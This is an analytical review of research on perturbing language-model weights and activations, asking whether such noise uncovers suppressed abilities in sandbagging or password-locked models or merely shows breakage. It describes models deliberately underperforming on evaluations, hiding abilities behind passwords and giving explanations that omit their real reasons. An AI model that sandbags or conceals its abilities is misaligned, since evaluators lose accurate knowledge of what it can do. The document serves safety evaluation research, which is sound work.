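# What a language model's behaviour under weight perturbation shows: latent structure or fragility

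## Changing a model's weights on purpose, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training (billions of them in most current models). Weight perturbation is any deliberate change to those numbers after training. Researchers add random noise to them, search for the most harmful change of a given size, exaggerate a change that earlier training made, or train the model further, and then look at what the altered model writes. It often does worse, but occasionally it passes a test it had been failing or writes something alarming that the unaltered model never wrote. Researchers disagree about what such a result shows. Some think it reveals something already present in the weights, while others think the output is only a result of damage to the model. The dispute matters for safety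 testing because evaluators want to know what a model is capable of but normally see only its behaviour.

### From weights to text

A model has d weights, and θ is the full list of them. The program first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then uses the weights in each of several dozen layers to compute an internal state, or activation, for every position in the prompt. As Laubrock explains in *Represented but misread* (2026), the state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones, and the answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. The model uses that state to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If token v has logit ℓ_v, its probability of coming next is proportional to exp(ℓ_v / T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token every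 time. Sampling draws one at random, and a higher temperature spreads the draws more widely. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs again, so one odd choice early on can change everything that follows.

Training sets the weights in stages. The first stages produce a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Fine-tuning is further training that gives the model a particular behaviour, such as following instructions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, divides base-model training into pretraining, midtraining and an extension to long texts. The base model then becomes an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example dialogues; preference tuning, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning. According to an influential view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, these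 later stages add little knowledge and mostly settle format and style. If that is right, a fine-tuned model still contains most of its base model, and perturbing the weights might bring parts of the base model back.

### Four ways to move the weights

Every perturbation replaces θ with θ + δ. What differs is how the experimenter chooses δ.

The simplest method is to add random noise. The experimenter draws a vector ε of independent standard normal numbers, one per weight, and sets θ′ = θ + σε, where the noise scale σ is the standard deviation of the change to each weight. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried values of σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and stopped there because the output became incoherent at higher values. The total distance moved is about σ√d, where d is the number of weights. With σ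 = 0.005, a typical weight shifts by only a few thousandths, but a model with seven billion weights moves a distance of roughly 418.

A worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation is the δ of fixed length that does the most harm. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, define it as

δ = arg max L(θ + αδ), subject to ‖δ‖² = d,

where L is a loss that rises as benchmark scores fall and α sets how far to go. They find it by gradient steps: they nudge δ in whichever direction raises the loss, rescale it to the permitted length, and repeat. The length d is the expected squared length of a standard normal vector, so the comparison with random noise is between directions and not between sizes.

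To scale a fine-tuning update, the experimenter subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the task vector τ = θ_ft − θ_base, then runs the model at θ_base + λτ. Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. A value of 2 exaggerates whatever fine-tuning did, and a negative value moves the weights in the opposite direction. In a variant, Chen and colleagues stretch the update to the same length as their random noise.

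Further training changes the weights one example, or one batch, at a time. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) writes each step as θ_i = A(θ_{i−1}, (x_i, y_i)), where A is the training algorithm, x_i an input and y_i the desired output. The perturbation δ is the sum of these changes, and it carries information from the examples into the weights. If a model can add after training on sums, it may have learned addition from them. A single draw of random noise carries no such information. But an experimenter who makes 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on some sums and keeps the best also adds information, though at most log₂ 5,000, or about 12 bits.

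Some experiments perturb the activations instead of the weights, replacing an activation h with h + δh rather than a weight matrix W with W + δW. Since (W + δW)h = Wh + δW·h, a weight change shifts the activations by an amount that depends on the prompt, whereas a fixed vector of activation noise shifts them the same way for every prompt. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works out the correspondence for the feed-forward unit in most current models. For small changes, a suitable shift just after the unit can account for what fine-tuning does to it. The match is only first-order, ignoring terms that grow with the square of the change, so it weakens as the noise gets larger. A layer also passes on its input combined with what it computes from that input. Changing the layer's output weights affects only the computed part, while shifting the combined signal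 moves both together. Results from activation noise are therefore relevant to weight noise, but they don't automatically apply to it.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) added noise later still. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, they froze every weight and added a fixed random bias to the logits. With the same selection of good copies and the same majority vote, this matched or beat weight noise on most reasoning tasks. The result is a reason to ask whether a gain under weight noise depends much on the network's interior.

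### Something real, or only noise

Fuzzing adds noise to a model's weights or activations in the hope of drawing out what the model would not otherwise reveal. Fabien Roger, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of the noise-injection paper, described the central difficulty in a 2025 post. If a noisy model writes something that looks badly misaligned, such as an admission of hostile aims or code with a serious vulnerability planted in it, the text may come from real misalignment or from the noise. Noisy models write many strange things, and an observer cannot tell which source is responsible by reading the text. The difficulty is milder when someone can check the answers. Roger's own experiments gave mixed results, but he thought that even rare correct answers could be useful in such cases.

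There are three readings of perturbed behaviour. The suppression reading is that perturbation reveals something the model already had by disrupting whatever was hiding it. Tice and colleagues base this reading on two principles. The first is that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already showing its true ability. The second is that noise in a model that is sandbagging (scoring below its ability by instruction, by training or for a strategic reason) will sometimes disrupt the underperformance and leave the ability partly intact. This requires the suppression to be more fragile than what it hides. There is some reason to expect this where the suppression comes from fine-tuning, since earlier work cited by Tice and colleagues found that fine-tuning only slightly modifies existing circuitry. It is less obvious for a disposition that formed over the whole course of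 training.

On the fragility reading, perturbation shows only how and where the model breaks. Its geometry comes from Chen and colleagues, who describe basins, which are regions around the weights where a benchmark score hardly changes and outside which it collapses. A model with noise added to its weights is then either much the same or broken, and peculiar text from near the edge of a basin shows only what happens at that edge. Chen and colleagues were asking why fine-tuning erodes earlier training, so applying their work to hidden abilities extends it.

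On the reachability reading, many behaviours lie near a model's weights, and perturbation lands on one of them rather than uncovering a hidden one. Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that large pretrained models have many neighbours that do better than the original on some task, and that these neighbours tend to be specialists that do worse on others. This conflicts with the first of the two principles behind the suppression reading, because improvement is not a sign of hidden ability if noise often improves models with no hidden abilities. It also fits poorly with the report by Chen and colleagues that different random directions give nearly identical results. Part of that discrepancy may come from a difference in method, since Chen and colleagues plotted one random direction per model, while Gan and Isola scored hundreds of noisy copies and counted those that did better than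 the original.

### Three things "latent" can mean

Much of the disagreement runs through the word "latent", which carries at least three claims of different strength.

The first is that the information can be decoded from the activations that the weights produce. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. In one of their twelve datasets, the model judges whether a stated sum is correct, and under "Bob" it endorses sums whose first digit is one too high. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, using only prompts without "Bob". On the "Bob" prompts, where the model gave wrong answers, the best probing method still recovered 89 per cent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, on a standard measure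 of how well a classifier separates true from false.

However, information can be easy to decode from a model's activations. In Laubrock's study, probes separated German texts written by people from those written by AI systems, while the models' own answers did not. But classifiers that only counted short runs of words also separated them, so the information was already in the text, and finding it in the activations shows little about what the model would do with it. Another of Laubrock's results counts against the view that fine-tuning covers up what a model has already learned. Probes decoded the truth of negated statements with accuracy at or near ceiling in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected those answers.

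A stronger claim is that the ability returns without new information. Donoway and colleagues give it a measure, the excess description length:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n·L_test(θ*).

The sum is the model's total prediction error, in bits, on the n training answers, with each error measured just before the model learned from that answer. The second term is the total error the finished model θ* would make on n fresh examples. The difference estimates how much usable information training added to the weights. A large improvement with very few bits added suggests that training elicited an ability the model already had, whereas the same improvement with many bits added suggests that training taught it. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models and reports that a few bits in a single example can often be enough to achieve a large fraction of a model's best performance. Accuracy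 before training can't distinguish the two cases, because a model can get the same score whether it lacks an ability or has it but doesn't express it.

The third claim is only that a small change to the weights can produce the behaviour. Gan and Isola measure this as the probability that a noisy copy of the model beats the original's score s by at least a margin m, P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m]. "Small" can also refer to the number of weights changed. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

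Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, give evidence both for and against inferring the second claim from the third. They added one constant vector per layer, identical for every prompt, to the activations of 18 models. This raised mean accuracy over 17 tasks from 0.620 to 0.746, level with the 0.745 of LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method with far more trainable parameters. They conclude that the base model already had the ability and the vectors only activated it. Early checkpoints of one model support this conclusion. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while the vectors managed only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods did equally well. The vectors seem to fail when the model does not yet have the ability. But training the same kind of vector also taught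 models an arbitrary letter cipher and a lookup table, whose contents could have come only from the training examples, so a small, simple change can also add something new.

### One sum, four outputs

Suppose developers have fine-tuned a model to raise the first digit of every sum by one, modelled on the error in the "Bob" prompts. When asked for 27 + 35, with options A (52), B (62), C (72) and D (82), the model picks C. An experimenter then adds noise to the weights and repeats the question, with fresh noise each time.

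One noisy copy writes that 7 and 5 make 12, carries the 1, adds it to 2 and 3, and arrives at 62. This is unlikely to be luck, since every step had to be right. Supporters of the suppression reading could hardly ask for better evidence that the noise broke the habit of giving wrong answers and left the arithmetic intact. A defender of the fragility reading can reply that the noise damaged the most recent training and uncovered nothing, but this concedes that working arithmetic had survived in the weights, which is most of what the suppression reading claims. On the reachability reading, the copy is one of many neighbouring models that happen to be good at sums, and the training in wrong answers plays no special part. The output alone cannot decide between suppression and reachability, but a comparison might. One could add the same noise to a twin that was never trained to give wrong answers,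 test it on sums hard enough that it normally makes mistakes, and see whether it improves as well.

(b) Another copy answers "B" and stops, which a random guess would do one time in four. A model trained to give wrong answers scores close to zero, so if noise destroys its ability to do arithmetic and it picks letters at random, its score rises to about 25 per cent. On a test of 100 such questions, the best of several hundred guessing copies would probably score in the high thirties. The fragility reading can explain all of this. Supporting the suppression reading would take scores well above what guessing and selection can produce, and on the reachability reading the copy may just be a nearby model in weight space that favours the letter B. Yet *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) lists five approaches to detecting sandbagging,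 including noise injection, and notes that none examines how answers are distributed across option positions.

(c) A third copy ignores the question and writes a clear paragraph about tides. Very little damage is needed for this, because each token conditions the next. Once the noise changes one early choice, the largely intact model continues fluently from there. On the fragility reading, the model has lost its connection to the prompt but can still write grammatically. On the reachability reading, it could always write about tides given another prompt, and the noise has moved its weights to a point where this prompt has the same effect. The suppression reading explains little here, since nobody supposes that the model was concealing what it knew about tides. If the paragraph were instead about a plan to deceive the developers, suppression would seem to explain a great deal, even though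 the noise may have produced the text in exactly the same way. This is Roger's difficulty, and in this case there is no known answer against which to check the explanation.

(d) The last copy prints a closing bracket over and over, which everyone calls breakage. On the suppression reading, the noise was strong enough to destroy the ability as well as whatever was suppressing it. On the reachability reading, the noise moved the weights past the nearby settings that can do the sum. Neither side can count the failure as evidence that the original model couldn't do arithmetic, because a model this broken would fail the sum whether or not the original could do it.

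## The view that perturbation uncovers suppressed abilities

Random noise affects all weights alike, so supporters of the suppression view have to explain why it would break the suppression before the ability. They argue that a model learns arithmetic, grammar and facts throughout pretraining, and that many parts of the network probably contribute to each. Fine-tuning that teaches the model to hide an ability is short and comes last. If it only adds a small mechanism to what is already there, noise may break that mechanism first.

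### Why the newer change might break first

A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a behaviour depends on the sum of k units in the network, that each unit contributes a signal s, and that noise adds an independent error of standard deviation η to each. The signals add up to ks. The errors partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only η√k. The ratio of signal to error is then

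√k · s/η.

If s and η are the same throughout, an ability that draws on 1,000 units has ten times the ratio of a suppression that draws on 10. At some noise levels, the suppression would then fail while the ability still worked. But this argument doesn't hold if each of the 10 units carries a signal ten times as strong, because the suppression is then exactly as robust as the ability.

If noise makes the suppression fail, it does so by disrupting the computation that the suppression relies on, not by undoing the fine-tuning. Noise with σ = 0.005 moves a large model's weights a long way in total, but only about 0.005 along any single direction chosen in advance. The direction back to the base model is one of these, and 0.005 is far too little to undo a typical fine-tuning update.

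The account also needs some adjustment when the suppression comes from a prompt, because the model is following an instruction and has not been fine-tuned to fail the test. Tice, Kreer and colleagues suggested in *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, a workshop abstract, that strategic underperformance may add a level of complexity and so be less stable. A model that fails on purpose might have to work out the right answer and then avoid it, and noise could disrupt the extra step. This is a guess about how models sandbag, and at least one model seems to do it more simply.

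### Wrappers in small models

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known version of the idea of a thin top layer, which they call a wrapper, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They argue that fine-tuning often leaves a pretrained ability f intact and adds a small transformation g, so that the model computes g(f(x)). Removing g should then bring f back.

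Jain and colleagues' main experiment used a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that had learned to count how often a letter occurs in a string. In one version, the pretraining questions were almost always about the letter a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. A model can solve that task by counting a and adding one. The fine-tuned model did well on strings with this pattern and badly on others, which suggests it had taken the shortcut. The team then searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve the model's performance at counting a. Deleting just 5 to 15 of them made it better at counting a and worse at counting b. Probes could still recover the count of a from the fine-tuned model's activations.

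This is good evidence that a wrapper can exist, but the conditions were favourable. The deletion worked when fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, which changes the weights only slightly at each training step. In a companion experiment, the team started from a transformer whose weights a compiler had written directly from a counting program. Fine-tuning it with a larger learning rate, on data that offered no shortcut, changed which letters the network attended to. So fine-tuning can change the underlying computation as well as add a wrapper. Jain and colleagues also used the old task to choose which neurons to delete, whereas random noise is unguided. Their result therefore doesn't show that noise would disable those 5 to 15 neurons before it damaged the counting underneath.

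They tried a more realistic case with models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again, and compared them with a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. Some of the suppressed models still wrote twists in 44 or 69 per cent of their stories before the retraining began, so the fairest comparison is with one that started at 12 per cent, as the control did. After 30 training steps, that model wrote twists in 56 per cent of stories and the control in 31 per cent. After 300 steps the figures were 69 and 44 per cent, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The suppressed model's early lead fits the wrapper account, but nearly every percentage in these results is a whole number of sixteenths, which suggests samples of about 16 stories. The gap at 30 steps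 may therefore be 9 stories against 5, which is weak evidence. The loss curves from the same experiment don't depend on counting stories, and they support the wrapper account more clearly.

### Abilities behind a password

Nobody can be sure in advance which abilities are hidden in a large pretrained model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. They fine-tuned models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For example, they trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model to imitate a one-billion-parameter general model whenever the password was missing. Because the password restores the ability, the experimenters know that it is there and how good it is.

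On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One worked solution is too little to teach competition mathematics, so the demonstration must have led the model to use an ability it already had. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less information than a full solution does. Training on one group of problems usually unlocked others too, even when each group had its own password.

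One of their sanity checks bears more directly on noise. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on the weak model's poor answers, which the lock had already taught them to imitate. If anything, this should have strengthened the lock, but correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks, even though the training contained no good answers. This is the closest the paper comes to supporting the claim that an unguided disturbance breaks the lock first, though the other two tasks showed no gain. The lock also extended to kinds of problem that the team had never locked, and fine-tuning on those problems was not an efficient way to remove it.

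The team then tried reinforcement learning, for cases where an evaluator can recognise a good answer but can't write one. The model produces answers, the evaluator scores them, and training reinforces the better ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding when the imitated weak model was good enough. It did much worse in mathematics, where the imitated one-billion-parameter model was so bad that the locked model rarely produced a right answer to reinforce. Noise might be especially useful here, since even an occasional correct answer would give training something to reinforce.

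Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether models were easy to unlock because they had been locked recently. They built small transformers that applied sequences of simple functions to a string of digits, and locked some by fine-tuning and others from the very start of training. The ones locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Among those locked by fine-tuning, longer fine-tuning made the lock stronger. The mechanism predicts both results, but they also limit how far it extends, because a model that became deceptive gradually, over much of its training, may resemble the harder cases. Even the harder cases could be unlocked with a small number of examples, but each network had only 18 million parameters. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a real hidden ability might depend on context in more complicated ways than a password check, and might be less prominent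 in the network than an ability they had deliberately strengthened before hiding it.

### Adding noise to sandbagging models

Tice and colleagues tested the prediction with random noise itself. They took models that they had prompted or fine-tuned to underperform and raised the noise step by step, repeating the process with five different noise vectors. They summarised each sweep with an improvement ratio,

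φ = (best score under noise) / (score without noise).

Their two principles imply that φ should stay at about 1 or below in an ordinary model and sometimes rise well above 1 in a sandbagging one.

They found large improvements in sandbagging models. One value of φ for Phi-3-medium, an open model from Microsoft, reached 10.286. A classifier based on how models responded to noise distinguished sandbagging from ordinary behaviour with 96.2 per cent accuracy. Probably the most striking case was Mistral Large, a much bigger model, which had been underperforming without any instruction to do so. Noise raised its score on 30 problems from 66.6 to 100 per cent. The work appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

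These results are the best direct evidence that perturbation uncovers suppressed abilities. However, φ could also be high because a noisy model is guessing, or because an experimenter ran many noisy copies and reported the one that did best by chance.

### What guessing can explain

Most of the tests were multiple-choice, so a model that fails on purpose can raise its score by starting to guess. If it initially scores 10 per cent on four-option questions and noise makes it pick letters at random, its score rises to 25 per cent and φ = 25/10 = 2.5, even though the noise has destroyed its ability to answer the questions.

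The same problem affects even the largest ratio, a φ of 10.286. It could describe a rise from 8 to 82 per cent, which would be strong evidence of recovered knowledge, or a rise from 2.4 to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. To three decimal places, 10.286 is 72 divided by 7, so it could reflect an increase from 7 right answers to 72. That would be impressive on a test of 100 questions, but on a test of 300 the final score would be 24 per cent, slightly below chance. Tice and colleagues don't give the absolute accuracies for Phi-3-medium, which would settle the matter.

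Another weakness of the ratio is that φ can't exceed 1 divided by the original score, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. An ordinary model that gets 70 per cent right can reach at most 1.43, while a model that gets 7 per cent right could in principle reach 14. Some of the difference in φ between sandbagging and ordinary models therefore comes from their different original scores.

The same worry applies to the classifier. If a model's score on a four-option test rises from 5 per cent to chance, 25 per cent, as the noise increases, its curve will differ from an ordinary model's whether or not any knowledge has returned. The classifier can therefore help catch sandbagging, but this is not evidence that noise restores an ability. An evaluator hardly needs the noise in that case, because the model's starting score is already well below chance. Clinicians who suspect a patient of faking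 memory loss already treat a score significantly below chance as a sign that the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them.

However, a model told to fail doesn't always score below chance. The pilot for *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* looked for below-chance scores in small models under a sandbagging instruction and found no significant case in 12 combinations. The follow-up used questions with ten options, where guessing would score 10 per cent. Llama-3-8B scored 38.0 per cent under an honest instruction and 21.7 per cent under a sandbagging one, mostly because it shifted its choices towards the middle of the list. It chose option E about half the time, even after the experimenter rotated the answers into new positions. With the rotated answers, its accuracy was 72.1 per cent when the correct answer was at E and 4.3 per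 cent when it was at A.

Guessing can't explain an improvement in a model like this. If noise turned its choices into random letters, its score would fall from 21.7 to 10 per cent, so any rise would have to come from knowledge. The finding is still a problem for the suppression reading, because the model doesn't appear to work out the right answer and then avoid it. Favouring a letter is, if anything, simpler than answering the question, so the argument from added complexity doesn't apply. But this is one model under one very explicit prompt, and the two others in the study barely complied with the instruction. How much of an improvement guessing could explain depends on the unperturbed score in each case.

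Mistral Large passes this test easily, because it started at 66.6 per cent and scrambling its answers could only have lowered its score. Free-form mathematics is another good check. The model must write out a number rather than choose a letter, which removes nearly all of the benefit of guessing. Tice and colleagues tried this with GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems, but they describe their sample there as limited.

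The experiments with password-locked models rule out the possibility that noise merely made the model overlook a sentence in the prompt, because the suppression is in the weights. Whether guessing could still raise the score depends on what the lock taught. A model trained to imitate a weak one will usually score near chance or above it, so scrambling its answers can't help much. A model trained to choose wrong answers starts below chance, so guessing could raise its score. The paper also reasonably controls for prompt length, since an instruction to sandbag makes the prompt longer and a model might respond differently to noise when given a longer prompt. This control doesn't rule out guessing, because a prompt of any length can push a model below 25 per cent.

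### Taking the best of many runs

The definition of φ takes the best score in a sweep, and the best of many scores is higher than a typical one even if the noise does nothing useful. Mistral Large makes a convenient example because its result rests on only 30 problems. A score of 66.6 per cent corresponds to 20 right answers. Suppose noise has no effect at all, and the model has a 2/3 chance of solving each problem on any run. The chance of at least 24 right answers is

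P(X ≥ 24) = Σ C(30, k) (2/3)^k (1/3)^(30−k), summed over k from 24 to 30,

which comes to about 8 per cent. That sounds fairly safe, but an experimenter who made 20 independent runs and kept the best would see 24 or more about five times in six. A rise from 67 to 80 per cent would therefore mean very little.

A perfect score, by contrast, has a probability of (2/3)³⁰, or about 5 in a million. Even if someone had picked the best of 500 noisy runs, luck would produce a perfect score in only about one in 400 such searches. This calculation assumes that all the problems are equally hard, which makes a perfect score as likely as it can be for a given average, so the true probability is lower if some problems are harder than others.

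Neither guessing nor selection explains the Mistral Large result, so something about the noise made the model better. We can't determine from either calculation whether sandbagging was involved, since Gan and Isola found that noise also improves some ordinary models on some tasks. The multiple-choice ratios are weaker evidence. Selection alone is unlikely to produce a φ near 10 on a test of any reasonable length, but guessing and selection together could account for the smaller ratios wherever the model started well below chance. For GSM8k, selection remains a concern because luck has a larger effect in a small sample.

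Later work had less success with the method. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that a variant of the noise sometimes raised performance but was unreliable, and that it didn't distinguish sandbagging from an innocent failure to draw out a model's full ability.

### Roger's experiments

In his own experiments, Fabien Roger perturbed the activations instead of the weights. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, and changed the activations at layer 7 of 28. He compared random vectors with vectors found by MELBO, a method that searches for a change of fixed size that alters the model's later activations as much as possible. The search does not use correct answers or the model's output.

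In the first experiment, Roger gave Qwen several maths questions in which a small square marked the correct option, then a new question with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen had no room to reason step by step, it usually chose the marked option. When Roger asked why it had chosen that answer, its explanation usually didn't mention the square. Its explanations mentioned the square more often under noise, and the MELBO vectors raised the frequency further. Roger counted an explanation as faithful if it contained the words "square" and "mark". In a control where the examples had no square, those words never appeared.

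The control rules out the possibility that noise makes the model talk about squares for no reason, but noise might still make the model more likely to describe whatever is in its prompt. The model could then mention the square without reporting why it chose the answer. A prompt in which the squares are present but unrelated to the right answers would help distinguish this from a true report of the model's reasons. If the noisy model still gave the square as its reason, its explanation would be false.

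In a simpler test of sandbagging, Roger told Qwen to solve arithmetic problems like a toddler who can't count well and always makes mistakes. Random noise and MELBO vectors both improved its accuracy a lot when he wrote the start of the answer, so that the model had to give a number immediately. They helped only moderately when the model could reason first. Its tendency to work step by step often led it to ignore the toddler instruction even without perturbation, which left less lost accuracy to recover. These gains are hard to attribute to guessing because the answers were free-form.

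Roger then tested a harder case, a password-locked maths model from his project with Greenblatt. He added random noise to its activations and gave it 32 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, without the password. The noise didn't help at all when the model always chose its most likely next token. When it sampled more freely, the best of 100 noise vectors gave a small improvement. The best-of-many calculation applies here too. If the locked model's true success rate on such problems is 3 per cent and each vector gets one attempt at each of the 32, there is a more than three in four chance that the best of 100 useless vectors will get at least four right, or 12.5 per cent, by luck alone. To check whether the gain was useful, Roger added noise while the model generated answers for reinforcement learning, hoping to find correct ones to train on, but it never really helped.

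This failure is more informative about the mechanism than the successes are. Roger also tested the noised model with the password, and its performance held up well until the noise became too strong. So at some noise levels, the model could still do the mathematics with the password but remained locked without it. The suppression reading predicts that the lock should have failed somewhere in that range.

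Supporters of this view can reply that Roger perturbed activations, while Tice and colleagues perturbed weights, and that he acknowledged weight noise had partially unlocked password-locked models in their work. The tasks also differed. Noise needs to unlock the model for only one token of a multiple-choice answer, but for hundreds of tokens of a written solution. For example, if the model had a 0.9 probability of staying unlocked at each of 20 steps, it would stay unlocked throughout only 12 per cent of solutions. But this second reply implies that noise is less likely to uncover the abilities that worry safety evaluators, such as carrying out a cyberattack, because they mostly involve long outputs.

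Roger called the overall results "lukewarm". Noise and MELBO gave some signal but rarely recovered a hidden behaviour in full, and the prospects seemed worst for complex behaviours that take many tokens. He still thought the approach promising, since people had tried only a small part of what was possible. In a comment on his post, a researcher who was developing MELBO further reported that, with a new training algorithm, a single vector had raised a password-locked model's score on MATH from 3 to 23 per cent. The claim is informal, but if it holds up, guessing would be an unlikely explanation for so large a gain on free-form problems. The model must then have kept much of its mathematical ability while locked, and adding one vector to its activations recovered part of it. However, finding that vector took a deliberate search, and random noise had not produced the same effect.

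## The view that perturbation shows only fragility

The fragility view starts from the difference between searching for a weight change and drawing one at random. A network with billions of weights can be changed in so many ways that some will almost certainly ruin it, however well it works, so finding a harmful change shows little about what the network contains. Random noise gives a fairer picture of nearby weight settings. On this view, it shows that a model behaves much the same as the noise increases, until it breaks down.

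### Two changes of the same length

Noise with σ = 0.005 moves a model with 7 billion weights a distance of about 418, but it moves the model only about 0.005 along any direction fixed in advance, such as the one that would damage its arithmetic most. A worst-case change of the same length moves the model the full 418 along that harmful direction, about 84,000 times as far.

The gap in damage can be wider still. Suppose that moving a distance t in the harmful direction raises the loss by ½λt², where λ is the curvature, and that moving in any other direction does nothing. Random noise then raises the loss by ½λσ² on average, while a worst-case change of equal length raises it by ½λσ²d, which is d times as much, or 7 billion times. Real models have many harmful directions, which makes the ratio smaller. The formula also can't hold over long distances, because a model can do no worse than fail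 every question. Still, the calculation shows how random noise can leave a model almost unaffected while a chosen change of the same size makes it collapse.

Chen and colleagues compare this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In a space with enough dimensions, at least one direction very probably ruins the network's output even when most directions are safe. Similarly, a search over 7 billion weights could probably make a competent model write almost any short passage, including an alarming one, whether or not the model was disposed to write it.

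### Basins and cliffs

Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of change on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They measured basic ability with MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects; mathematics with GSM8k; coding with HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks; and safety with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They scored each answer as a success or a failure. For the random case, they gradually raised the noise scale along one random direction and ran the benchmarks at each step.

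Qwen2.5-7B's scores stayed at 0.84 in mathematics and 0.76 on MMLU up to a noise scale of 0.0015. Its coding score started at 0.88 and was still 0.80 at 0.003, but it fell to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. Because the coding score declines gradually before it drops sharply, "basin" describes its curve only loosely. The flat region also depends on scoring finished answers, since scores based on the probability of the right answer change smoothly.

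A model's output can still change while the model stays inside a basin. Chen and colleagues gave noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B a harmful request and always took the most likely next token, so that only the noise could change the output. Every copy refused, but the wording of the refusals differed.

One random direction might be unrepresentative, so Chen and colleagues sampled directions at random and counted how many left the score exactly unchanged. They then used the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate a lower bound on the true proportion. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, they report with 99 per cent confidence that over 90 per cent of directions form a strict basin at σ = 0.01. At σ = 0.02 the bound drops to 65 per cent.

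These noise scales are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The same model's coding score has already reached zero at 0.006, the description of the test gives a range that stops at 0.003, and elsewhere the paper puts the safety basin at 0.003. The result is better evidence that most directions behave alike than that the basin extends to 0.01. Even taken at face value, it leaves room for up to one direction in ten to be an exception, and experimenters are looking for such exceptions when they score hundreds of noisy copies and keep the best.

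In the most harmful direction that Chen and colleagues found, by contrast, every score collapsed at the smallest step they plotted, in all three models and on all four benchmarks. The curves coincide exactly, so we can't tell from them how much smaller a step would have been enough. Less destructive directions can do selective harm, such as removing a model's safety behaviour while its other abilities remain.

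The paper also proves a guarantee that applies in every direction, including the worst. Let p be the average score of noisy copies of the original model, and p′ the average score of noisy copies after someone has changed the weights by Δ. Then

p′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a change of length 0.003 can't bring the score below about 0.61. At a length of 0.01, the guarantee has shrunk to 0.02 and is practically worthless. Yet random noise with σ = 0.003 moves a 7-billion-parameter model a distance of about 251 and does little harm. The guarantee runs out so early because it has to cover the worst direction as well.

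Chen and colleagues measured a distance of 26 between the weights of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. All the training that turned a text predictor into an assistant therefore moved the weights about a tenth as far as noise of length 251, which leaves the assistant's scores nearly intact. Noise of this size clearly doesn't remove fine-tuning in general. If the suppression reading is right and the noise disables a suppression, that suppression must be unusually delicate.

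Basins grow with model size. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, had a smooth curve and no real basin. Measured by noise per weight, the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion one's. Because the larger model also has more weights, the total distance it can move before failing is about four times as great. Larger models are therefore harder to break at random, so mild noise is less likely to show anything. The same σ is also a harsher test for a small model than for a large one.

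### One weight among billions

A destructive change can be very small. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero, and the model began to write gibberish. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts each token, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70 to 35 per cent. When the team kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest others, average accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

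Yu and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to an early layer, where the super weight multiplies an activation that is already large. This produces an enormous activation that later layers carry forward at the same size and position, whatever the prompt. Without the super weight, the model shifts probability towards punctuation and common words such as "the". Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent, while the damaged model's most probable next word was "the", at 9.0 per cent.

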